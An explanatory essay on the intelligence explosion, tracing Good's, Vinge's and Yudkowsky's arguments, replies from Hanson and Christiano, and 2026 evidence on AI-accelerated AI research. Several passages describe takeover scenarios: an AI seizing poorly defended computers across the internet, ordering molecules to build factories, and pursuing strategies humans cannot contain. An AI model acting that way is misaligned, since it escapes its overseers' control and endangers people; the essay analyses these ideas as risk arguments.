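# The Intelligence Explosion: Yudkowsky's Argument for a Sudden Jump in AI Capability That Humans Cannot Anticipate

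## What an intelligence explosion is and where the idea came from

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which each improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up the next, compressing years of progress into months or less. It would end in superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically all intellectual work. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who has argued about it since the 1990s, made the stronger claim that AI able to improve AI would leap far past human ability, too quickly for people and institutions to foresee it or respond.

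For decades, mostly enthusiasts discussed the intelligence explosion, and in *The Singularity* the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) regretted that academics had largely left it to internet forums and popular books. Specialists have since taken it more seriously. In a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, 53% saw at least an even chance of a feedback loop that would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years (cited in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*).

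The dispute reopened in November 2026 with *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, now improves its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Outsiders have little evidence to check such an extrapolation because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

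### Good's argument and its missing step

Good worked the idea up from talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, according to a note of his that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. The argument in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is very short:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
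3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any human can.
4. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The third step follows almost by definition, since such a machine, if it could exist, would be better than people at designing machines. The fourth step does not follow, despite Good's "unquestionably", because an explosion requires more than one better machine. Each machine has to design its successor, and the gains must not shrink along the way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical essay on the feedback loop, treats the repetition as implicit in Good's text. The condition on the gains is the harder one. Chalmers calls it the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

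A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on it. Suppose every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before. After 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. Now take a case that Chalmers raises, in which a 10% gain yields only 5% at the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The chain of ever better machines can continue for ever, and the total gain never reaches 22%. (Both sums presuppose that it makes sense to multiply intelligence by a number, which is itself open to doubt.)

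The thesis could fail if the gains shrink, if intelligence has a ceiling, or if more intelligent systems are not much better at designing others. But it only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence. The argument also doesn't require "intelligence" to be a single thing. Chalmers suggests that programming ability would be enough, provided that better programmers can build still better programmers and that other abilities people care about rise along with it. He also restricts the conclusion to a world without "defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of will to continue, or deliberate prevention. The argument is therefore conditional, and its most important condition is an empirical question that no definition can settle.

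Good opens his abstract by stating that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century. He said it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

### Vinge's wall across the future

Good declined to speculate about the machines that would come after the first, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, developed this remark into a thesis in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He argued that creating minds greater than human would mark a point past which existing models of the future are useless, and he called that point the singularity.

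Vinge argued by comparison with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments much faster still would differ from humans as much as humans differ from animals, and developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, might come within a century. Science-fiction writers, whose work involves extrapolating into the future, had already run into what Vinge called "an opaque wall across the future".

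Vinge thought prediction would break down after the event, but he was willing to forecast its date. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought the immediate trigger would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers responsible for it. As for what would happen a month or two later, he conceded, "I have only analogies to point to". His comparison with animals makes a very large gap plausible, but it does not establish that people could predict nothing across it.

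### Four separate claims

In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky complained that people had mixed together several ideas about the singularity. He picked out three: smooth, accelerating change that people can extrapolate, Vinge's unforeseeable future, and Good's feedback loop. In their strong forms, these ideas contradict one another. Someone who extends the historical trend in computer chips to 2099 assumes that the future stays predictable after smarter-than-human minds appear, which contradicts Vinge. They also assume that those minds do nothing to speed up the trend, which contradicts Good.

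The dispute involves four separate claims: that progress will be fast, that it will be discontinuous, that AI improving AI will cause it, and that nobody can anticipate the outcome. A person can accept any one of them and doubt the rest.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and its speed is how long that passage takes. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds the start and end of this period hard to pin down and prefers to look at physical technology. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. A low answer means that human-level AI changes rather little, while the highest answers mean that centuries of technological progress happen within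 months.

A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend. Its size is the number of years of progress, at the old rate, that it delivers at once. Very fast progress can happen without one. Chalmers quotes an illustration from Yudkowsky's early writing. Yudkowsky later disowned it as a forecast, but the arithmetic still works. In it, computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers. Once the designers are programs running on those computers, each doubling halves the calendar time to the next.

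| Time since the programs took over the design work | Speed of the computers |
|---|---|
| Start | 1 |
| 2 years | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 |
| 3 years 6 months | 8 |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 |
| 3 years 10½ months | 32 |

The curve through these points is smooth, but the last three doublings in the table take only ten and a half months in total, and the curve approaches infinity at the four-year mark. Physical limits would stop any real process before then. A government that began a year-long inquiry at the three-year mark, when the machines were only four times as fast as at the start, would publish its findings too late. The example also shows why people disagree about what counts as a jump. The later doublings would look like a sharp break from the trend to a forecaster who had assumed a fixed two-year doubling, but not to one who had noticed the doubling times shrinking.

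The third claim is about the cause, recursive self-improvement, which is AI contributing to the making of more capable AI, whether by changing itself or by building a successor. This broad definition, in line with *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, includes cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and the company wrote there in 2026 that "we are not there yet". Much confusion comes from this difference, because recursive self-improvement is already under way in the broad sense but nobody has achieved it in the narrow one. It is also not the only conceivable source of a leap. According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvement of AI by humans may produce big enough leaps before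 recursive self-improvement does.

The claim that nobody can anticipate the outcome combines separate claims about whether people can predict when a takeoff will start, how fast it will go, and what the resulting AI will do. Vinge was confident about when it would start but despaired of predicting what the AI would do.

### How AI improves today

Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, first so that the network predicts text well and then so that it succeeds at tasks. Developers build better systems with more computing power, better algorithms, and more or better data.

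In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Tim Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate the growth in computing power and the improvement in algorithms. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, and spending on it grows about 2.5-fold. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year, mostly through many small changes rather than breakthroughs. The product of these three rates is about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Data is harder to express as a rate. Developers may run short of high-quality training material, and one remedy is to train models on data they generate themselves.

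Genewein and colleagues point out that if each fixed step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, exponential growth in effective compute produces only linear progress in ability. Tenfold growth in effective compute therefore does not necessarily make AI ten times as capable. This is the old question of whether the gains in Good's argument shrink, in a form that researchers can try to measure.

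AI can feed back into several of these inputs. Forethought, a research organisation, distinguishes three loops, in which AI improves software, chip design and chip manufacture respectively. The software loop has the shortest delay because each cycle requires only training a new model, while each cycle of the manufacturing loop requires new factories. Most arguments for a very fast takeoff therefore rely on the software loop, and they depend heavily on how far software can improve with the same stock of chips.

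### Two yardsticks

One measure of how fast AI is improving is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Evaluators time skilled people on each of a large set of tasks, then give the same tasks to the AI. Its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and the evaluators find the length at which it succeeds half the time. Anthropic cites horizons on software tasks of about four minutes for its best model of March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that.

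These hours measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI runs, and an AI with a 12-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length. The figure also depends on which tasks are in the set. The original ones leaned towards work that a computer can check automatically, such as coding, where training is easiest. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did worse on those that call for judgment. When asked to design new tests for AI, they produced none that the evaluators thought useful.

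The other measure is a capabilities index. A benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, stops being informative once every good model scores near 100%, which can happen within two years. An index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into a single score. Because different models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a statistician can estimate each test's difficulty and each model's ability on one scale, and so compare older and newer models that never took the same test. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its points have no natural unit, so people compare how fast scores rise. The estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled is one such comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that, on the company's own version of the index, the latest year brought roughly two years' worth of progress at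 the earlier rate, though this does not mean that Claude became twice as intelligent.

### The three positions

Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump, in which self-improvement within a single project carries AI far beyond human ability before anyone outside can respond. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also expect change to become very fast eventually, but only after a gradual build-up. Hanson thinks this build-up will be spread across many actors, and Christiano thinks it will make AI useful for research well before its progress becomes explosive. Sceptics expect no takeoff, because they think AI that automates research will speed it up only modestly or just keep it from slowing down.

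## Yudkowsky's case for a sudden jump

Yudkowsky argued for a sudden jump at greatest length in late 2008, in an exchange of blog posts with Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these posts. "Foom", their word for the jump, imitates the sound of something bursting into flame. Yudkowsky expected the jump to take weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

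Yudkowsky proposed several mechanisms for a sudden jump. In his posts, he listed cascades, cycles, insight and recursion, along with the speed of electronic circuits and the spare computing power that better software could use. He also included "magic", his word for the tricks that a smarter mind finds and a less intelligent one fails to foresee. He called the list "somewhat ad-hoc". Most of the items could break a trend on their own, and he thought an AI that improves itself would probably meet several of them at once.

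### Cascades and insights

A cascade is a series of improvements in which each makes a different one possible. Yudkowsky's example in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) is farming. Settled farmers traded with one another repeatedly, trade led to debts, and the need to record debts led to writing. Farm surpluses also fed cities, where a person could spend a whole life on one subject. Yudkowsky suspects that this specialization added more to knowledge than the growth in population did.

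Yudkowsky guesses that something similar happened in human evolution, though fossils do not show the order of events. In his account, apes that became better at modelling one another also became better at modelling themselves. This supported language, which led to politics, which rewarded outwitting rivals. Natural selection could have worked at a steady rate throughout and still produced what looks from a distance like a jump, because each step made the next one easier.

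Yudkowsky uses "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. Evolution has produced few equivalents. One is the ribosome, the part of the cell that builds proteins, which could make far more kinds of protein than organisms were using when it evolved. Programmers who had such an insight into intelligence might suddenly pull ahead of their rivals, and so might an AI once it could do its own AI theory.

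Cascades are much easier to find in the past than to forecast, and Yudkowsky admits that predicting what will cascade seems very difficult. The examples show that steady effort can produce sudden results, but they give no reason to expect the next cascade in AI at any particular time.

### Fermi's pile

A cycle is a more regular process, in which the output of one round becomes the input of the next. Yudkowsky's example is the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction. When a uranium atom splits, a process called fission, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is 0.9994, one fission leads to an average of about 1,700 in total before the chain dies out. If k is 1.0006, the chain on average keeps growing until something stops it.

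On 2 December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team tested a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. Fermi had calculated that the reaction would become self-sustaining between layers 56 and 57. The pile now had 57 layers, and rods coated with neutron-absorbing cadmium held the reaction back. As the team drew out the last rod in stages, the radiation rose each time and then levelled off. At 3:25 in the afternoon, Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the radiation would keep rising. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later, by which time fourteen doublings would have multiplied it by about 16,000. The value of k, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused, was 1.0006.

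A difference of about a tenth of a percent in k separated a reaction that fades from one that grows without limit, though the individual neutrons behaved the same way in both. Anyone who judged layer 57 by the behaviour of layer 56 would have had no warning of the change. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) also cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed power from the atom as "moonshine" in 1933, when physicists needed hours of work to split a handful of nuclei. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI might likewise make a huge jump in intelligence after crossing some threshold.

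Yudkowsky (2013) also draws a lesson about speed from Fermi's reaction in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The reaction grew slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fragments, and the pile needed them to raise k above 1. The prompt neutrons, which emerge at once, gave a k of only 0.9946. If they alone had given a k of 1.0006, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second, and Fermi's fourteen doublings would have taken less than 1.5 seconds.

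The counterpart in AI is the generation time, which is how long an improved AI takes to help build a better one. It is short if the AI can rewrite its software or rent more machines, as in a pile running on prompt neutrons, and longer if the AI has to wait for someone to build a chip factory, as in Fermi's pile.

Yudkowsky used the pile again in 2021, when he and Christiano argued over Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano expects slightly worse AI to exist before any very powerful AI, and to change the world first. Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse version would exist, but pointed out that a pile just short of critical had existed an hour before Fermi's success and produced no useful power. His main expectation was that economic growth would stay at about 5% a year until the catastrophe, with no spectacular growth beforehand to serve as a warning.

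Yudkowsky states in a footnote to the 2013 paper that he does not intend the uranium pile as an argument by analogy. Each fission resembles the last, but an AI has to find a new improvement each time, so its k would not stay constant. A capable AI might also look for ways round an obstacle, whereas uranium does not push the cadmium rods back out. A reader of the 2008 post raised a more awkward point. Fermi predicted the threshold because he had a theory of neutrons, but in the debate Hanson claimed to have a tested theory, while Yudkowsky mostly warned against trusting such theories too far.

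Yudkowsky largely conceded this in 2013, writing that nobody understands the possible designs for thinking machines well enough to reach a conclusion the way Fermi did. He still hoped to answer the rougher question of whether self-improving AI can go critical at all. Fermi's pile shows that smooth changes can conceal a threshold, but other evidence is needed to show that AI has one.

### Recursion

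Yudkowsky relies most on recursion, which he explains in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) with the example of a friend who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. The friend's income never grows, but it would double about every fourteen years if he reinvested the payments at the same rate. *Hard Takeoff* (2008) expresses this contrast in equations. Without reinvestment the total grows linearly (y = mt), while with reinvestment it grows exponentially, because its rate of growth is proportional to what has already accumulated (dy/dt = my).

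People have reinvested knowledge in this way for thousands of years, but in Yudkowsky's view they have never reinvested it in the brains that produce it. Farming, science and computers did not let anyone enlarge their brain, speed up their neurons or improve how those neurons learn. An AI could make the equivalent of all three changes to itself.

Programs that work on themselves already existed in 2008, and none had set off an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky discusses the obvious cases in *Recursion, Magic* (2008). An optimising compiler turns code that people write into faster machine instructions, and a programmer can run it on its own code. The compiler then does the same job faster, but it is no better at finding improvements. Suppose, generously, that the extra speed lets it find a few more. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, the second brings the total gain to 24% and the third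 to 24.8%, and the total never passes 25%. Each gain yields a further gain one-fifth its size, so k is only 0.2.

EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, came closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. It used rules of thumb, some of which proposed changes to other rules and even to themselves. For example, it began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. EURISKO became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human before. Then its improvements stopped producing further improvements, even though Lenat helped weed out bad rules. Yudkowsky blames a lack of insight. The program modified itself blindly or by simple procedures, which is a slow way to search an enormous number of possibilities.

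Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962, Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team developed the mouse, hypertext and networked computing years before others did, and demonstrated the mouse and hypertext to a thousand professionals in 1968. Hanson argued that this small group had a long head start in technology that is unusually good at improving itself. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community.

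Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's computer mouse was not recursive enough. It made its users perhaps 10% more effective at some tasks but did not change their brains. If each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point, the outcome might have been very different.

These answers are reasonable, but Yudkowsky worked them out after the event. He offers no measurement that an observer in 1980 could have used to predict that EURISKO would stall, or that anyone could use to identify a system about to take off. He also told Hanson, in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, that most AIs would not take off and that a recursive process can stay stuck for a billion years.

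*Hard Takeoff* argues that a system feeding its output back into itself should either peter out or explode. A gentle takeoff would need gains that diminish at exactly the right rate, which Yudkowsky compares to passing through a keyhole. A commenter named Phil asked how Yudkowsky could call a six-month takeoff unlikely while denying that anyone can calculate a takeoff's course. Yudkowsky answered that judging the size of a keyhole is easier than plotting a path through it. Only a narrow range of the speeds at which an AI might improve would look gradual to humans, and he saw no reason for an AI to fall within it.

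Phil gave a reason to think the process begins inside the narrow band, which is that humans do the work of improving AI at the start, perhaps for many years. How quickly the process leaves the band depends on the size of the gains. Yudkowsky's equation, dy/dt = my, doesn't support a sudden jump because, as another commenter observed, it produces smooth growth for every positive m. The keyhole argument gives good reason to doubt that growth will stay at today's rate forever, but little reason to expect the change within weeks.

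### Spare hardware and the speed of electronics

In *Hard Takeoff* Yudkowsky imagines an AI running on a thousand processors that improves itself so slowly that the changes it already has in mind would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a large number legally. If it now has 10,000 times the computing power, and this makes it only ten times as effective at improving itself, the fifty years shrink to five. Every later improvement also runs on 10,000 times the hardware, so it is more likely to lead to others. The extra hardware is like a great deal of uranium added to the pile at once.

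Researchers often call such spare capacity an overhang. Yudkowsky sees another one in the speed of individual operations. Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second, twenty million times as fast. The brain runs enormous numbers of neurons in parallel, but Yudkowsky suspected that much of this parallel work only makes up for their slowness. He also suspected that a mid-sized cluster with the right software could think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power. If so, getting AI right would bring a sudden jump, because serious thinking would begin to run at the speed of electronics.

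Some readers disputed this description of the brain, and the AI that has since worked best also relies on massive parallel computation. The argument also assumes that hardware sits idle until good software arrives. Today's developers already spend heavily on chips and use them to train and run models, which leaves less room for a surprise of this kind. Part of the argument still holds, because a developer that has trained a model can run many copies at once, each producing text and code far faster than a person types.

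### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

By 2013 Yudkowsky had put the question in economic terms, as one about returns on cognitive reinvestment. These returns are the thinking ability an AI gains when it uses its existing thinking ability to improve itself, whether by acquiring hardware or finding better algorithms. He describes three possible worlds, which differ in the size of these returns.

In the first case, which he calls a fizzle, k is well below 1. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance, so an amount of work w might produce an improvement of only log(w). With natural logarithms, a million units of work yield about 14 units of improvement. Adding those 14 to the million and repeating the calculation still yields about 14. Machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann might exist in this case, but millions of them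 would achieve little more than one, and few would be worth building.

In the second world, k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy. AI gradually takes over more of the work, and growth speeds up until the economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. Yudkowsky attributes this view roughly to Hanson and notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

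In the third, prompt k is well above 1. The first AI to achieve sustained returns rewrites its software and acquires much more hardware. By the time these gains run out, it can predict the structures of proteins. It sends designs to laboratories that make molecules to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the products to build molecular factories and then faster processors. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a specialised program that does not improve itself, largely solved the prediction of protein structures from their sequences. Yudkowsky was right that AI could do this, but it did not need an intelligence explosion first.

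Yudkowsky thinks the history of human evolution counts against the fizzle. If each step in intelligence needed ten times the effort of the last, *Homo sapiens* should have taken ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor, but it did not. Brains did not have to grow exponentially either. A human brain is about three times as large as that of a typical primate of human size, and its prefrontal cortex is about six times as large. Yudkowsky called his comparison of intervals "incredibly oversimplified" and allowed that better brain "software" may account for most of the gain. The evidence still suggests that intelligence did not become drastically harder to improve between the ape level and the human level. It doesn't show whether the same holds beyond the human level, because evolution has produced nothing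 there to measure.

Yudkowsky uses chess to argue that returns depend on the method. Michael Vassar, in a comment that *Hard Takeoff* repeats, observed that people who study chess for twice as long seem to gain about twice as much in rank, while a program that searches through possible moves needs exponentially more time for equal gains. Yudkowsky found this unsurprising, because IBM's Deep Blue searched the raw tree of moves, whereas its opponent Garry Kasparov worked with patterns that summarise vast numbers of positions. An AI that understood its problems as Kasparov understood chess could, he argues, avoid the logarithmic returns that produce the fizzle.

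Today's models learn patterns, but their returns on computing power still follow Deep Blue's curve if each fixed step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute, as in the example that Genewein and colleagues give. Better algorithms can offset these diminishing returns only while researchers, human or artificial, keep finding them.

The paper calls for models that could settle such questions and does not claim to have settled them. In *New report*, the post announcing the paper, Yudkowsky also questioned Good's starting point, a machine that surpasses every human at everything. He thought such a machine would be enough to begin an explosion, but that the minimum was far lower. If he is right, the loop could begin before anyone agrees that AI has reached the human level.

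### The chimpanzee and the human

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence comes from evolution. By the figures he uses, humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their DNA and separated only a few million years ago. Their brains have the same main parts, and the clearest difference is that the human brain is three or four times as large. Yet humans have been to the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. On this reading, a modest change in a mind's design can enormously change what it can do. Making one brain larger also matters more than adding more brains, since four chimpanzees together don't equal one human. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky drew only a tentative conclusion from this comparison, because several million years leave time for a long cascade of adaptations, and human intelligence may not have come from a single final change.

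Christiano replies in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction in forests, not for technological ability. Talent for engineering or for building up a culture brought little benefit there. When these abilities became useful, evolution could improve them quickly because it had not been selecting for them before. Progress tends to be smooth in whatever a process is optimising and can be abrupt in everything else. AI companies constantly optimise for usefulness, so by this argument they should not miss a large and easy improvement in it for long.

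*Why our universe has already had its one and only foom* makes a related objection. It argues that the chimpanzee brain was already highly developed in most respects but lacked symbolic thought, so adding that one ability produced an almost discontinuous jump. A system that develops evenly would not make such a jump.

These replies weaken the argument considerably but do not refute it. Current AI is also lopsided. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), suggests that a lack of long-term memory and continuous learning may be holding AI back. Christiano would reply that developers know about such gaps and are working on them, so partial solutions should appear before complete ones.

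Increasing the size of AI models has not had the effect that a literal reading of the comparison would suggest. The same supplement cites an unofficial estimate that OpenAI's models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, far more than the factor of three or four between chimpanzee and human brains. The models improved greatly, but none became far more capable than the rest of the world.

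### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and no records of human games. According to *The Problem* (2025), by Yudkowsky and five co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it was stronger than any human after three days. Within about a year, Go programs as a whole had gone from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

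Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson, who had stressed the slow build-up of knowledge across many people and tools. AlphaGo Zero had a fairly simple design, used none of the knowledge of Go that humans had built up over centuries, and did better without it. It also spent almost no time at the human level, which fits a picture in Yudkowsky (2006), a draft of the 2008 chapter, where the whole range from "village idiot to Einstein" is a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human.

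Hanson answered that computer scientists have long had simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists and fit statistical models far better than anyone can by hand, but no collection of such tools had yet amounted to general intelligence. He counted AlphaGo Zero as one more valuable tool. Its success did not show how many others a general AI would need, which Hanson thought would determine whether one team could find them all before anyone else.

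Hanson has the stronger argument about whether a single project could take over. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can easily play millions of games against itself. Few parts of scientific research are like that. AlphaGo Zero also did not redesign its own learning method, so its rise shows how fast ordinary training can be but is not an example of recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky is still right on the narrower point that a program's progress need not slow when it reaches human ability.

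Language models have been slower to cross the human range, spending years between poor and excellent human performance at many tasks. Yudkowsky has defended his picture by putting the crossing at less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. That is short compared with the field's history, but far longer than the weeks or hours he described in 2008.

### From hand-written code to trained networks

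The AI in the 2008 posts improves by rewriting its own source code. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) had earlier sketched what such a mind might contain, dividing intelligence into many specialised, interdependent processes, arranged in levels that run from code through the senses and concepts to thoughts and deliberation. Programmers would have to guide a new AI's improvement at first. In a passage that the website *Intelligence Explosion* reproduces, Yudkowsky compares the new AI to a baby that would stall almost immediately if it had to improve itself. The decisive moment would come when the AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook on the subject, and so could take over all of its own development.

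Yudkowsky had little faith in trained neural networks, the approach that prevailed. In the 2006 draft, he compared early researchers' hopes for them to alchemy, because the researchers expected intelligence from a process they did not understand. He was wrong to doubt how far such networks could go, but he was more perceptive about the danger. In the same draft, he warned that researchers might build a working AI from accumulated techniques without deeply understanding the result. MIRI now makes much the same complaint about current models, which it describes as "grown", not designed.

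A commenter called luzr foresaw the difficulty this creates for Yudkowsky's 2008 argument. Under *Hard Takeoff*, luzr wrote that an AI's code would probably be short and already well optimised, and that its mind would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients that nobody could easily improve by inspection. Large models have turned out much like this. A model cannot fix its own reasoning by editing a few lines of code. It can help write training software, design experiments and generate data, but somebody then has to train a successor, which takes time and many chips.

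Another commenter replied that there is nothing magical about the word "self", since building a better AI works as well as becoming one. That is correct, and luzr had already granted that an AI could build a better successor. But each generation takes longer to build than Yudkowsky imagined, and the work needs resources that no small team has. Outsiders also have more to notice, such as chip purchases and data centre construction. And AI has begun to take part in AI research well before it can do all of that research, so the point at which it "understands AI theory" looks less like a single threshold than it did in 2008.

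### The argument in 2025

Yudkowsky's recent writing depends much less on recursion. *The Problem* gives several reasons why AI would not stop for long at the level of the best human scientists, and self-improvement is only one of them. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and computers can have far larger memories than brains. Evolution has tried few designs for intelligent minds. The width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains, while engineers can often enlarge an AI by connecting more processors. The claims that such an AI would pursue goals, and probably the wrong ones, do not involve self-improvement.

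In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI will "probably" cross critical thresholds and that a very rapid self-improvement loop is "decently likely". The loop is one of perhaps a dozen possible thresholds. Their central claim, that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses humans. They think the speed at which this happens makes little difference to the outcome. A fast takeoff matters to them mainly because it would leave less time to act after the danger became obvious.

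Defenders of the 2008 argument can therefore give up much of it and keep the warning. But speed probably matters more to the outcome than Yudkowsky and Soares allow. A critic in the comments on *The Problem* judged an AI takeover about a third as likely if researchers have three years with AI near the human level before it becomes clearly superintelligent. The figure is one person's guess, but the reasoning is sound. During those years people could study systems close to the dangerous kind, use them for safety research, and see some failures while they were still small enough to correct.

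## Why a smarter mind is said to be beyond human anticipation

Extra years with near-human AI help researchers only if they can tell roughly what a more capable system would do and when it would arrive. Yudkowsky doubts that they could tell either. His argument about behaviour is more precise than the popular idea that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible, and he accepts that people could predict quite a lot.

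### Predicting the winner but not the move

When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, its programmers could not have predicted its exact moves. If they could, they would have been able to play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves. They still knew that it would make moves that led towards winning. Yudkowsky calls this *Vingean uncertainty*, after Vernor Vinge, in an entry of that name in Arbital, an online reference work on AI. The term describes a situation in which someone can't predict a smarter agent's particular actions but can predict that it will reach its goal.

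The entry includes a thought experiment to show how this differs from plain ignorance. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and a spectator gives each a probability of 5%. These are fair odds, since exactly one of the 20 will be played. Now imagine a second player, RandomBlue, that picks each move at random according to the spectator's odds. The spectator's forecast for the next move is the same for both players, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to beat almost anyone and RandomBlue to lose to any competent player.

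An opponent should also react in opposite ways to a surprising move from the two players. When RandomBlue makes a move that looks poor, the move probably is poor, and the opponent can expect to win sooner. The same move from Deep Blue should worry the opponent. Deep Blue plays whichever move it rates most likely to win, so it must have rated this one above the move its opponent thought best. The opponent has most likely missed something.

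A being with unlimited calculating power could work out the odds for the whole game from its odds for each move. People cannot calculate that far ahead, so they have to base their belief about who will win on something else, such as the program's record or an understanding of how it searches.

Mind Matters (2019) presents the argument as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The proof rules out complete prediction but not partial prediction. A club player can often guess a grandmaster's move, for instance when there is only one sensible way to recapture a queen, but will miss the difficult moves that tend to decide games.

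Self-improving AI would face the same problem. An AI that designs a smarter successor is in the position of Deep Blue's programmers. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that the AI has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Each system in a chain of successors would have to rely on general reasoning about the next one's design, and a mistake in that reasoning could carry over to every later system.

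### Options that nobody has listed

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, argues that people may be unable even to list the options open to a smarter agent, whereas a chess player who cannot predict Deep Blue's move can still list the legal ones. He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or say precisely what it can and cannot do. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but easily containable off it, because the novice knows that it won't reach out and knock over the pieces.

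In a stronger form of the argument, people would not recognise the winning strategy even if they saw it. Yudkowsky imagines someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house and might think of bringing in cold water from a river. A complete drawing of an air conditioner would not help, because nobody then knew how the pressure of a gas relates to its temperature or that electricity could drive a compressor.

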